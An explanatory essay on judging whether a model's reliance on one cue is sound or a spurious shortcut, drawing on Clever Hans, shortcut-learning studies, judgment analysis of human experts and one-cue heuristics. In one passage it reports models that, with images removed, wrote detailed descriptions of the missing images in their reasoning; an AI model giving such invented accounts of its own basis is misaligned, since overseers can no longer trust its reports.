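# Telling a Sound Expert Cue from a Spurious Shortcut in AI Model Reasoning

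## Why is a model that relies on one cue hard to judge?

Machine-learning models read X-rays, sort job applications and answer medical questions, and researchers have several ways to explain what drove a given output. According to these explanations, a decision often depends mostly on one patch of an image or one phrase in a document. The overseer, the person or team who decides whether the model's reasoning is acceptable, then has to work out whether relying on so little is a fault. Psychologists faced a version of this problem with a horse long before such models existed.

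Clever Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany whose owner, Mr. von Osten, had trained him to answer questions by tapping a forefoot. Admirers believed that he could read, do sums and name the weekday of a date. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst described the tests that explained the performance. Pfungst compared trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present did. With number cards, Hans tapped correctly in 98% of the 42 trials where the questioner had seen the card, and in 8% of the 49 where no one had. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst another, so that only Hans could know the total. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, and 29 of 31 when the experimenters repeated the sums knowing the totals.

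Tests with large blinders showed that Hans needed to see the questioner. He was right 89% of the time when he could and 6% of the time when he could not. Questioners unknowingly started the tapping by bending forward very slightly to watch the hoof, and stopped it with a tiny upward jerk of the head when the count reached the right number. When Pfungst asked for 3 plus 4 but deliberately stayed bent until the count reached 14, Hans tapped 14. Earlier tests had used blinders too small to block the view reliably, and Hans had answered many of those questions correctly. Pfungst suspected that a newspaper report of Hans succeeding in blinders came from such a test.

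In the ordinary show, the questioner always knew the answer, so the head movement and the sum always indicated the same number. More shows like this could not have revealed which one the horse was using.

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patches of edge and texture, and the other was a deep neural network. They scored almost the same on horses, 80.45 and 81.60 in average precision, a measure on which 100 means that every horse picture ranks above every picture without a horse. The researchers then used heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that contributed to the output. The heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider for the neural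 network, but for the older classifier they highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a copyright watermark.

The older classifier no longer recognised the horse when the researchers removed the watermark, and it labelled a sports car "horse" when they pasted the watermark onto the photograph. The dataset had been in use for almost a decade before anyone noticed the marks. The neural network also used a spurious cue. It recognised aeroplanes partly by the artificial padding at the image borders, which the researchers had missed when they went through the heatmaps by hand. The name "Clever Hans effect" is still used, and Pathak, Gupta and Jain's *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* collects cases from many other fields, including speaker-identification systems that learned to recognise the microphone instead of the voice.

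But a skilled professional may also base a decision on one sign and be right. If someone could draw a heatmap of that person's judgment, it would have one bright spot, as the watermark classifier's did, and the record of past successes might look much the same. An overseer therefore has trouble telling a good cue from a bad one, because the explanation has the same form in both cases.

The problem persists with newer models. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 configurations of open models on medical exam questions that come with an image. Accuracy averaged 62.63% with the full question and 53.96% with the image withheld, so a correct answer was weak evidence that a model had used the image. They also decline to sort cues into good and bad types. A chest tube visible in an image may be what one question asks about, but may reveal the answer to another.

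Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, removed the images from six benchmarks of visual understanding and tested four leading models of the time, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models kept on average 70–80% of their usual accuracy. In their written reasoning, they described the missing images in detail, and the researchers noticed no difference between these descriptions and those of real images.

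### The terms

Some vocabulary makes the problem easier to state.

- A *cue* is a piece of information in the input that a person or model uses to reach a judgment. The watermark was one, and so was the jerk of the questioner's head.
- The *target* is what the judgment ought to be about. For Hans's admirers the target was the sum; the head movement tracked what the questioner believed the sum to be.
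- A *sound cue* keeps predicting the target where people will use the model, and suits the decision they are making. The outline of the animal is a sound cue for finding horses in photographs.
- A *spurious cue* predicts the label in the training data for reasons that do not hold, or do not help, in use. The watermark predicted "horse" only because of where some of the pictures came from.
- A *confounder* is a third factor with links to both cue and target, which makes them go together. A hospital is a confounder if it leaves its own metal token on every X-ray and also sees an unusual share of pneumonia.
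- *AUROC* is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so that 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. At an AUROC of 0.9, if one picks a sick and a healthy patient at random, the model gives the sick one the higher score nine times in ten.

AUROC, like any average, depends on the make-up of the test data. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, give a medical example using plain accuracy. In their skin-lesion training set, a coloured patch appears in nearly half of the benign pictures and in none of the malignant ones. They trained a standard image network on this set, then tested it on pictures that included malignant lesions with a patch inserted. An overseer who saw only the overall accuracy of 84% would have had no reason to look further, but the network recognised 57% of the malignant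 lesions without a patch and only 37% of those with one.

### Shortcuts, and why training favours them

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to more demanding conditions, such as real use. In their account, only some of the rules a network could implement fit the training data, and fewer also work on new examples from the same source. Shortcuts are the rules that meet both conditions but fail on examples that differ systematically from the training data.

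In their toy example, a small network learned to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were in the other two corners. At least three rules would therefore classify the pictures correctly: go by shape, count the white pixels (the moons were smaller), or go by location. Test pictures with the same layout cannot show which rule the network uses. It had learned location, and when the researchers moved the shapes around, it did no better than guessing.

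For one-cue models, it matters that this definition depends on an intended rule but doesn't specify how many cues a rule should use. Geirhos and colleagues accept that people, not the data, decide which rule is intended. They point out that ignoring some evidence can be a virtue, since an object recogniser should ignore where in the frame the object sits. They also warn against always treating the way humans decide as the standard, because in medicine one may want a model that does better than people.

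Networks often learn shortcuts because of both their data and the way they are trained. Cows mostly stand on grass, so grass predicts "cow", and larger datasets usually preserve such patterns. A classifier learns whatever separates the classes in its training data, and nothing in training requires it to learn what a cow is. Geirhos and colleagues add that cross-entropy, the usual measure of a classifier's errors during training, makes a network more likely to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor that works.

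Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, make "simple" precise by treating learning as compression. On their account, a network behaves as though it chose the rule *p* with the lowest total cost in bits:

total cost = L(p) + N × D(p)

L(p) is the length of the shortest description of the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per example needed because the rule's predictions differ from the true probabilities. In an invented example, a background-colour rule takes 100 bits to describe and 0.2 extra bits per example, while a body-shape rule takes 1,000 bits to describe and 0.05 extra bits per example. With 1,000 training examples, the colour rule needs fewer bits in total, 300 against 1,050. The shape rule needs fewer only beyond 6,000 examples.

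In theory, collecting more data helps a model learn a robust rule, but only up to a point. A very large dataset can also lead the model to learn a complicated rule that recognises which setting each example came from and exploits the quirks of that setting. Such a rule may fail in a new setting. Marty and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits to which they had added a simple misleading cue (colour) and a complicated one (a bank of small watermarks), and the networks switched between cues in the predicted order. There may be a middle range of dataset sizes in which models learn the robust rule, but an overseer will seldom know whether a given model was trained on a dataset in that range.

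A model can also learn a shortcut before anyone has chosen a task for it, and developers who build on that model can inherit the shortcut without training on it themselves. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, studied models that learn general-purpose representations of images without task labels. On top of one such model, PubMedCLIP, they trained a detector for COVID-19 in chest X-rays. It reached 88.6% accuracy, with sick and healthy cases weighted equally, but it raised a false alarm for 40% of the scans without COVID-19 from the more varied of its two image sources. The researchers traced the problem to PubMedCLIP, which represented COVID-19 scans as similar because of text annotations printed on them.

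### What the explanations are

Layer-wise relevance propagation, the heatmap method that exposed the watermark, passes the model's output score backwards through its layers and divides it among the pixels, so that the pixels' shares add up to the score. The resulting heatmap shows which parts of the image contributed to the score, but not what about those parts mattered.

Software produces a counterfactual image by altering the input as little as it can until the model changes its answer. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* describes a system that adds signs of disease to a photograph of a healthy retina while keeping the patient's blood vessels in place. Comparing the two pictures shows a change sufficient to flip the model's decision.

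A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to reconstruct the activity at some point inside the model while keeping only a few of its own features active at once (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Ideally, each feature stands for one concept, so the active features show which concepts were present in the model's processing of a given input.

A written chain of thought is text that a model generates before its answer, usually as a series of steps. It reads as an account of the reasons for the answer, but the invented images that Asadi and colleagues collected show that this account can be wrong.

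### Three separate questions

There is no point in arguing about whether a cue is good unless the model uses it. A heatmap or a chain of thought can suggest that it does, but Pfungst needed blinders and deliberate head movements to be sure which cue Hans used, and Lapuschkin and colleagues needed to cut the watermark out of one picture and paste it into another.

Whether the cue keeps working depends on where the model will be used. The same Fisher vector classifier that used the watermark recognised boats mostly by the water at the bottom of the picture. This rule works decently for ordinary photographs of boats and could continue to do so for years. But when Lapuschkin and colleagues tested the classifier on an image of a shipwreck lying on land, it labelled the image "aeroplane".

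A model can rely on a cue that predicts well but is still the wrong basis for the decision. Suppose a model screens X-rays for collapsed lungs by looking for the chest tube that doctors insert to treat them. The tube may predict the condition in every hospital that uses the model, but it picks out patients whose doctors already know they have it. Geirhos and colleagues describe a different sort of case, a hiring tool that Amazon developed from past human decisions. The tool favoured men, and removing applicants' names did not help, because it could infer gender from details such as the name of a women's college. Gender did predict whom the company had hired before, so more test data of the same kind would only have confirmed that the cue was reliable.

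## How many cues do human experts use?

Psychologists have a standard way to find out which cues a professional relies on, called judgment analysis. The researcher writes a set of cases that share the same list of cues but differ in their values, and a judge rates every case. In an early example, Slovic had two stockbrokers rate stocks on the basis of 11 factors. The researcher then fits a statistical model to the ratings. The usual choice, which Beckstead (2007), in *A note on determining the number of cues used in judgment analysis*, sets out in full, is a regression equation:

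rating = b₀ + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + … + bₖXₖ + e

Each X is the value of one cue. Each b is that cue's weight, the amount the predicted rating changes when the cue rises by one unit and the others stay the same. The constant b₀ is the predicted rating when every cue is zero, and e is the part of the rating that the model doesn't explain. Researchers often count a cue as "used" if its weight is statistically significant, meaning that if the judge had ignored the cue, chance would seldom produce a weight so far from zero.

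Asking judges which cues they use is easier, but people tend to report using more cues than these equations detect. Judgment analysis is more like Pfungst's tests on Clever Hans, in which the researcher varies the input and observes which changes affect the answers.

### Auditors and students

Ettenson, Shanteau and Krogstad (1987) applied the method to auditors, the accountants who check companies' financial statements. Professionals and accounting students judged materiality, which is whether an amount is large enough to matter to people who rely on the accounts. Both groups had roughly three significant cues, but only the professionals had one that dominated their judgments. The professionals were also more consistent in their own judgments and agreed more with one another.

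Shanteau (1992) reviewed studies of this kind and argued that experts differ from novices in which information they use, not in how much. On this view, the students could not tell which cues deserved the most weight.

The auditor study cannot show that the professionals were right, because a materiality judgment has no correct value to score it against, as Davis and Solomon (1989) point out in *Experience, Expertise and Expert-Performance Research in Public Accounting*. Auditors also seldom get timely feedback on these judgments, so years of practice may not make them better, and Davis and Solomon doubt that experience is a good proxy for expertise. The professionals may have agreed with one another partly because they had similar training.

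Experts' consistency is better evidence, since inconsistency is known to reduce accuracy. Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* describes an experiment by Goldberg in which 29 clinicians judged from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a regression model to each clinician's judgments, then tested both clinicians and models on new cases. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Each model contained only the clinician's own weights but applied them the same way every time. However, a judge can also apply a bad cue consistently, as a classifier that relies on a watermark does.

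### Problems with counting cues

A figure like "about three cues" is less reliable than it looks. Beckstead's main example is a 1978 study by Phelps and Shanteau, in which the same seven livestock judges rated the breeding quality of young female pigs from written descriptions and from photographs. The judges had an average of 10.1 statistically significant cues when they rated 128 descriptions, in which 11 cues varied independently, but only 0.9 when they rated photographs. Phelps and Shanteau attributed the difference to correlations between characteristics in real pigs. Beckstead noticed that each judge had made only 16 judgments from photographs, too few for most weights to reach significance. Many of the cues were more strongly related to the judgments from photographs than to those from descriptions.

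For example, a judge rates 30 cases that each have six cues, and one cue's estimated weight is 0.267, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in the estimate) of 0.146. The weight is 1.83 times its standard error, below the 2.07 needed for significance, so the researcher would record the cue as unused. Yet if the judge's true weight were 0.267, a study like this would detect it only 42% of the time. With 40 cases of the same kind, the ratio would have been 2.19, and the researcher would have recorded the cue as used.

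The number of cues that experts appear to use also depends on the significance threshold and the type of model. For 26 psychiatrists who decided whether to prescribe a drug based on eight symptoms, the average was 2.4, 1.9 or 1.0 cues, depending on which of three common significance levels one applied. Dhami and Harries fitted two types of model to the same 100 decisions by medical practitioners, and got an average of 3.13 cues from regression and 1.22 from a simpler matching rule.

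Beckstead explains that smaller weights reach significance more easily when the equation fits a judge's ratings well, and it usually fits a consistent judge better. In the auditor study, the professionals were more consistent than the students, so the method was probably better at detecting their minor cues. The students may have used more cues than the count suggests, in which case the two groups did not really use the same number. The finding that one cue dominated the professionals' judgments is safer because it depends on the size of the weights, not on how many were significant.

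Judgment analysis also doesn't show how experts choose their cues, because the researcher supplies the list. Bonner (1990), in *Experience Effects in Auditing*, argues that experience may help most with choosing what to look at. An earlier study found that experience made no difference when auditors rated the controls on a company's payroll. Bonner points out that the study gave these auditors their cues. They also put the most weight on whether different people handled different duties, which is one of the first things auditing courses teach.

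Bonner compared managers, who had about five to seven years' experience, with staff who had two. Both groups had training and practice in judging the risk that a company's own controls would miss a serious error. Only the managers had much training or practice in judging the risk that the auditors' analytical procedures would miss one. Experience improved the choice and weighting of cues in the second task, but not in the first. Knowledge of the particular task helped the managers, and general seniority seems to have added little.

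When people have to look up information themselves, experts sometimes look at less of it. Wiggins and O'Hare (1995) gave 40 pilots a series of decisions about flying in doubtful weather, with 50 items of information available from a computer menu. The novices opened the most items and the experts the fewest. This is compatible with the auditor result, because a pilot may open an item and give it no weight.

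### Experts who disagree about the cue

In a study by Garcia-Retamero and Dhami (2009), experienced burglars, police officers and graduate students were given eight cues about two homes, such as location, and decided which home was more likely to be burgled. A rule called take-the-best, which uses only the most important cue that differs between the two homes, best predicted the choices of the burglars and the officers. A rule that weighs and adds up all the cues best predicted the students' choices.

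So both expert groups, like the auditors, seemed to base their decisions on very little information, but the two groups disagreed about which cues were important. In a related experiment, participants also ranked the cues by how useful they were for predicting burglary. The officers' weights and rankings were closer to the students' than to the burglars'. Yet members of each expert group agreed with one another more than the students did, and their answers varied less when the researchers changed how participants responded.

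Burglars and police officers were both consistent, and each group largely agreed among themselves. But the two groups ranked the cues differently, and at most one ranking can be the best guide to which homes get burgled. This makes it hard to recognise a sound cue from the way an expert uses it. The burglars' ranking is perhaps the better guide, since what burglars look for helps to determine which homes they choose, but this reason comes from how burglary works, not from the pattern of judgments.

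### A cue that novices learned in a minute

Chick sexing is a better test because there is a right answer. Egg producers want to separate female chicks from males within hours of hatching, and professional sexers do this by looking at a roughly pinhead-sized bump inside the chick's vent. They sort around 1,000 birds an hour with over 98% accuracy, and when in doubt they can cut the bird open to check.

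For *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (1987), Biederman and Shiffrar watched and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years. They asked him to circle the important part of each picture in a published set, and noticed that the bump was convex in males and flat or concave in females. When they showed Carlson a sketch of this contrast, he agreed that it was diagnostic.

They then tested whether the shape could explain the experts' skill. People with no experience sorted 18 pictures, half showing males and half females. Some then spent about a minute reading a single sheet that explained where to find the bump and what shape to look for, and sorted the pictures again in a different order. A comparison group did the task twice without instruction. Five professionals, with an average of 24 years in the job, sorted the same pictures.

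| Group | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Novices who read the sheet | 60.5% | 84% |
| Novices without instruction | 59.0% | 54.1% |
| Professional sexers | 72% | – |

The novices did not become better chick sexers than the professionals. The pictures came from a collection of rare and difficult types, and the professionals never got the most common types wrong. When Biederman and Shiffrar weighted the scores by how often each type occurs, the professionals' expected accuracy rose to 84.1% and the instructed novices' to 89.8%. They suspect that much of the remaining gap between the professionals' scores here and at work comes from the use of photographs. With a live chick, a sexer can gently squeeze the bump and watch its shape change.

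Before instruction, the pictures that novices found hard correlated only weakly (0.21) with the ones that professionals found hard. After instruction the correlation was 0.82, higher than the 0.57 between two randomly chosen halves of the professional group. This is good evidence that the professionals had been relying on much the same cue that the novices were taught, because two groups using different cues could reach similar accuracy but would be unlikely to make mistakes on the same pictures.

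One sheet of paper can teach the cue, but the job still takes years to learn. The sexers estimated that they needed about 2.4 months to reach 95% accuracy and between two and six years to reach their best. Several said they spent the extra time learning all the different "types", the unusual shapes in which it is hard to see whether the bump is convex. None of them remembered anyone showing them a simple diagram. Much of their skill therefore lay in reading one cue correctly in difficult cases, which a count of cues would not measure.

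### Cues that experts could not describe

According to Horsey's *The art of chicken sexing* (2002), expert chick sexers often have no idea how they decide. They look at the chick and simply see that it is male or female. Kahneman and Klein describe a study by Crandall and Getchell-Reiter of nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive. When the researchers asked how, the nurses at first could not explain.

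The researchers had more success when they asked the nurses in detail about particular incidents. They identified a range of cues and patterns, some of which had not appeared in the nursing or medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A reviewer who relied on textbooks might have thought those nurses were making an elementary mistake.

Crandall and Gamblian later confirmed the findings with nurses from a different hospital, then built a training programme that spread widely through the profession. The confirmation at a second hospital makes it less likely that the cues were a habit of one ward. It is still a weaker check than opening up a chick, since nurses in two hospitals could share a mistaken belief. The early detections are stronger evidence, because blood tests later showed that the nurses had been right.

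### Cues that experts should have ignored

Experts also use irrelevant information. Gaeth and Shanteau (1984), in *Reducing the influence of irrelevant information on experienced decision makers*, studied 12 experienced student soil judges, who estimate how much sand, silt and clay a sample contains by looking at it and handling it. Irrelevant information influenced their estimates. A lecture did very little to reduce this influence, but hands-on training with samples reduced it significantly and made the estimates more accurate. When the researchers retested five of the judges more than a year later, the training still appeared to be working.

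In the chick study, by contrast, a minute's reading was enough, perhaps because it is easier to start using a good cue than to stop using a bad one. The soil judges had to break a habit, and telling them about it was not enough.

Auditors have the same weakness. Perry (2015) summarises several experiments in which irrelevant details about a client weakened the effect of relevant evidence on auditors' judgments, especially among less experienced auditors. In one of them, *The Effect of Experience on the Use of Irrelevant Evidence*, audit seniors and the more experienced managers and partners judged whether a company could stay in business. In some of the experiments, time pressure reduced the influence of irrelevant details, apparently because it made auditors concentrate on the relevant evidence. These results support Shanteau's view that experts are better at choosing information, but the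 advantage is only partial. In Perry's own survey of 149 auditors and other accounting professionals, irrelevant details still changed judgments significantly.

Knowing more can make people's forecasts less accurate. Yates, McDaniel and Brown compared undergraduate finance students with graduate students, whom they regarded as "semi-experts", on forecasts about companies' shares. The graduate students did worse, probably because they had learned about more cues and gave weight to some that did not predict anything. A longer list of reasons would still have made their forecasts look better informed.

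The number of cues is therefore a poor measure of skill. Chick sexers relied largely on one cue and the nurses on a range, yet both groups could do something most people cannot. People can trust the chick sexers' cue because someone checked it by opening the birds, and a model's cue needs a similar check.

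## When is it sound to decide on a single cue?

Doctors must quickly judge whether a heart attack patient is at high or low risk. In *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) describe a decision tree by Breiman and colleagues that uses at most three yes-or-no questions. If the patient's systolic blood pressure is below 91, the tree classifies the patient as high risk, and the doctor can ignore all other information. Otherwise, it classifies patients under 62.5 years old as low risk, and older patients according to whether their heart is beating unusually fast. The tree classified patients more accurately than some far more complex statistical methods.

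Some patients' cases are decided on a single cue even though many others are available. Whether this is sound depends on how good the cue is, what the other cues would add, and how much data there was to learn from.

### How good is the cue?

Psychologists measure this with *cue validity*. Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues (2008), in *One-Reason Decision Making*, define it for choices between two options. One takes all the pairs in which the cue favours one option over the other, and counts how often following it gives the right answer (R) and the wrong answer (W):

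validity = R / (R + W)

A cue's validity counts only the pairs that the cue tells apart. In *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) took the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants and asked which city was larger in each of the 3,403 possible pairs. One cue was whether a city had a football team in the top league. It told apart 30% of the pairs, or about 1,020. The city with the team was larger in roughly 890 of these and smaller in 130, so the cue's validity is 890 / (890 + 130), or 0.87.

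A cue can have high validity and still be of little use. Being the national capital had a validity of 1.00 but distinguished only 2% of the pairs. Someone with no other cue would have to guess the rest. Validity also depends on the set of cases. The football cue might do much worse among small towns, or in a country where another sport is more popular.

### A weak judge or an unpredictable environment?

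Someone who predicts badly may be using poor cues, using good cues inconsistently, or trying to predict something that nobody could. The psychologist Egon Brunswik's *lens model* helps distinguish these possibilities. In the model, the cues sit between the target and the judgment like a lens, because the judge has access to the target only through the cues.

Later researchers turned this picture into an equation. They fit two regressions to the same cases, using the same cues. One predicts the target, and the other, as in judgment analysis, predicts the judge's ratings. Then:

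rₐ = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Each letter stands for a correlation, which is 1 when two sets of numbers rise and fall in perfect step and 0 when they have no linear relation.

- rₐ is the judge's *achievement*, the correlation between the judgments and the true values.
- Rₑ is the predictability of the environment, the correlation between the true values and the first regression's predictions.
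- Rₛ is the judge's consistency, the correlation between the actual judgments and the second regression's predictions.
- G is the correlation between the two regressions' predictions. It is high when the judge weights the cues in much the same way as the best prediction of the target does.
- C is the correlation between the two regressions' errors. It is above zero if, for example, the judge uses a helpful cue that is missing from the list.

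Two invented judges both have an achievement of 0.405, with C at zero. The first works in a predictable environment (Rₑ = 0.90) and weights the cues well (G = 0.90) but is erratic (Rₛ = 0.50). The second weights them perfectly (G = 1.00) and is consistent (Rₛ = 0.90), but the environment is hard to predict (Rₑ = 0.45). With perfect consistency, the first judge would reach 0.81 and the second only 0.45. Training makes sense for the first judge, while the second needs better cues or an easier question.

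The equation also explains why Goldberg's regression models of clinicians beat the clinicians. Each model kept the clinician's G but raised Rₛ to 1. Kahneman and Klein cite a large meta-analysis of lens-model studies by Karelaia and Hogarth, which found that this effect is widespread and confirmed that inconsistency was crucial to it.

The equation doesn't include the number of cues, so a judge who uses one cue can still have a high G if that cue provides most of the power to predict the target.

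### Take-the-best

Gigerenzer and Goldstein proposed take-the-best, the rule that best predicted the burglars' and police officers' choices. It applies to choices between two options. If a person has heard of only one of them, and familiar options tend to score higher, the person picks that one. If both are familiar, there are three steps:

1. Search rule: go through the cues in order of validity, starting with the highest.
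2. Stopping rule: stop at the first cue that tells the options apart.
3. Decision rule: choose the option that this cue favours. If no cue tells them apart, guess.

Gigerenzer and colleagues use take-the-best to judge which of two American cities had the higher rate of homelessness, using data from the 1980s. The most valid cue (0.90) was rent control, which went with more homelessness. Los Angeles had rent control and Chicago did not, so the rule correctly picks Los Angeles. Neither Chicago nor New Orleans had rent control, so the search moves to the second cue, a low rate of vacant housing. Only Chicago had a low rate, and the rule correctly picks it. Between Chicago and New York, the search stops at rent control, which only New York had, and the rule wrongly picks New York. Chicago had 6,618 homeless people per million and New York had 5,024.

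Take-the-best bases each decision on one cue, but the cue can differ from one decision to the next. The classifier that identified horses by a watermark had no good second cue to use when the watermark was missing.

Deciding on a single cue does no harm if the remaining cues could not have changed the answer. For example, a linear rule might score each option by adding up the weights of the cues in its favour, with four yes-or-no cues weighted 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. If option A has only the first cue and option B has the other three, A wins by 1 to 7/8. If the options tie on the first cue, the second (1/2) outweighs the last two together (3/8). Take-the-best, which decides on the first cue that separates the options, will therefore always agree with the full sum if it uses the cues in this order. If all four weights were 1, B would win by 3 to 1, but take-the-best would still choose A.

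The same contrast appears in the lens model. If the four cues vary equally and independently, a judge who uses only the first has a G of about 0.87 with the halving weights, but 0.50 with equal weights.

In *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*, Şimşek looked for weights of the first kind in 51 datasets from fields such as medicine, ecology and sport. They were uncommon, appearing in an average of 17% of the fitted linear rules when all the cues had yes-or-no values. Yet choosing by the first cue that differed between two options gave the same answer as the full rule in an average of 93% of pairs with yes-or-no cues, and 83% when the cues kept their original numerical values. One reason is that cues often favor the same option. In about half of the yes-or-no pairs, none of the cues conflicted.

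However, in one of the numerical datasets, the first-cue rule had only 51% of the full rule's accuracy, no better than tossing a coin. An overseer would need to know which kind of dataset a model's task resembles, and an explanation that highlights one cue does not provide that information.

### Contests with regression

In those examples the weights were given. In practice, someone has to estimate them from data, and then the one-cue rule can do better than the full sum. Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested this in 1999 on 20 prediction problems, including house prices, professors' salaries and school drop-out rates. The problems had between 11 and 395 objects and between 3 and 19 cues. Each method learned from one part of the data, then made choices about objects that it had not seen. Todd and Gigerenzer report the averages:

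| Method | Cues looked up | Correct on data used for learning | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Equal weights for all cues | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| One cue at a time, in random order | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression was the most accurate on the data it was fitted to, but less accurate than both take-the-best and equal weights on new data. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) report in *Homo Heuristicus* that experienced decision theorists, asked to guess the result, consistently expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression. Half the problems came from a regression textbook, so it's hard to argue that the researchers picked them to favour their own rule. Still, a three-point lead is modest, and the safer conclusion is that using one cue at a time often loses little accuracy.

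Gigerenzer and Brighton explain the result by dividing a method's prediction error into three parts:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

If we fit the same method to many samples from one environment, bias is the gap between the truth and the average prediction, and variance is how much the predictions change from sample to sample. Noise is the error that no method could remove. A flexible method can match almost any pattern, so its bias is low. But in a small sample it also picks up accidental patterns, which raises its variance. A method that ignores most of the cues can pick up fewer of these accidental patterns.

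Nine cues can be put in 362,880 orders. Researchers found the order that worked best for half of the German cities and compared it with the simple order by validity. Gigerenzer and colleagues report that the simple order was more accurate on the other half of the cities.

Flexible methods can need a great deal of data before they outperform simpler ones. Volz and Gigerenzer (2012), in *Cognitive Processes in Decisions Under Risk are not the Same*, describe a study of a Nobel prize-winning method for dividing money among investments. By the study's estimate, an investor with 50 assets would need about 500 years of stock data before the method did better than splitting the money equally.

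But having little data isn't always a reason to rely on one cue. Luan, Katsikopoulos and Reimer (2012), in *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, simulated decision-makers who used cues of varying validity. When the cues differed greatly in validity, one decision-maker who knew how they ranked was more accurate than a majority vote of 100 who each looked up cues at random. When the validities were close together, groups of five or more who looked up cues at random did better, because between them they used more of the cues. Close validities are also hard to rank from a small sample.

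### Criticism of take-the-best

In 2003, Chater, Oaksford, Nakisa and Redington tested take-the-best on the German cities against stronger methods than regression, including a neural network. Take-the-best matched or beat them all when the methods learned from up to 40% of the cities, but the complex methods did better with more data. On this evidence, deciding on a single cue is sound only while data are scarce.

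Brighton replied in 2006 that these tests had included the cities used for learning, which favours methods that overfit. In a reanalysis that tested only on new cities, take-the-best was ahead at every sample size, and an analysis of 20 datasets suggested that this was usual.

This is a good reply for problems of that size, but the largest of Czerlinski's 20 problems had 395 objects, and an image classifier may learn from millions of pictures. With so much data there is less variance to avoid, so the case for ignoring cues is weaker. The result also depends on which method the rule is compared with. Şimşek used a form of regression that restrains the weights to limit overfitting. The first-cue rule had on average 98% of this method's accuracy with yes-or-no cues and 94% with numerical ones, so it came close but usually didn't do better. Gigerenzer and Brighton also built an artificial environment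 with weights like 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, where take-the-best should have been ideal. It did worse than a version that ordered the cues by taking into account how they depended on one another.

Other critics doubt that people can rank cues by validity, since they would have to keep a tally for every cue. Lawrence, Thomas and Dougherty (2018), in *Long-term serial position effects in cue-based inference*, had 22 participants learn to predict which of two companies had the higher share price. Two of the cues had the same validity, 0.71, but one gave most of its correct answers early in each block of training. When participants could see only one cue and chose one of these two, they favoured the one that had been right early. They also preferred clearly better cues, so they had learned something about validity. But an expert's favourite cue may partly reflect the order in which the expert saw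 cases.

### When experience teaches the right cue

Take-the-best works only if someone has put the cues in a reasonable order. Professionals mostly order them through experience, and Kahneman and Klein, who came from opposing camps, set out to agree on when such experience deserves trust. Kahneman was known for experiments that exposed errors in intuitive judgment, and Klein for studying people such as fire commanders, who often make good decisions without comparing options. They settled on two conditions.

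First, the environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, even if the expert can't name them. A burning building probably gives some sign that it is about to collapse. Public information is unlikely to predict how a share will do, because the price already reflects it. The regularities can be statistical, as in poker, where good bets pay off over time even though players can't win every hand.

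Second, the person must have had enough opportunity to learn these regularities through long practice with quick, clear feedback. An experienced fire commander may not have had that opportunity with skyscraper fires in which the building's heat shielding is unexpectedly damaged.

In the lens model, the first condition concerns Rₑ, and the second affects whether a judge can achieve a high G and Rₛ.

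The expert's confidence is not one of the conditions. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt certain of how each would turn out. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were nearly worthless, but he felt as strongly as before that he understood each candidate. Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often comes from how well the information fits together, not from how good it is. Several weak cues that repeat one another can therefore make a person very confident.

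The conditions may also hold for one part of a job and not for another. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and believe it is the rule among professionals. Auditors who are good at checking accounts receivable may be much worse at recognising signs of fraud, and weather forecasters are better at predicting temperature than hail. An expert's general reputation for skill is therefore weak evidence that any particular cue they use is reliable.

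Sometimes feedback is plentiful but misleading. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls such environments *wicked*, and gives the example of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, but did not wash his hands, so he spread the disease. Patient after patient then fell ill as he had predicted, and his rₐ would have been very high.

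### The same questions for a trained model

A model learns from *labels*, the answers attached to its training examples. For a model, the first condition therefore requires that these labels be tied to the target in a stable way. Kahneman and Klein list similar requirements for replacing human judgment with an algorithm, including a reliable and measurable criterion, a body of similar cases, and a low chance that changing conditions will make the algorithm obsolete.

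Labels can fail this test from the start, as they did for Amazon's hiring tool, which learned whom the company had hired rather than who was good at the job. They can also go wrong later. Suppose a hospital uses a model to decide which patients to examine thoroughly for a disease, and records everyone else as healthy. Doctors will find most of the disease among the patients the model flagged. If the developers then retrain the model on these records, its earlier predictions will seem to have been right, much as the typhoid doctor's did.

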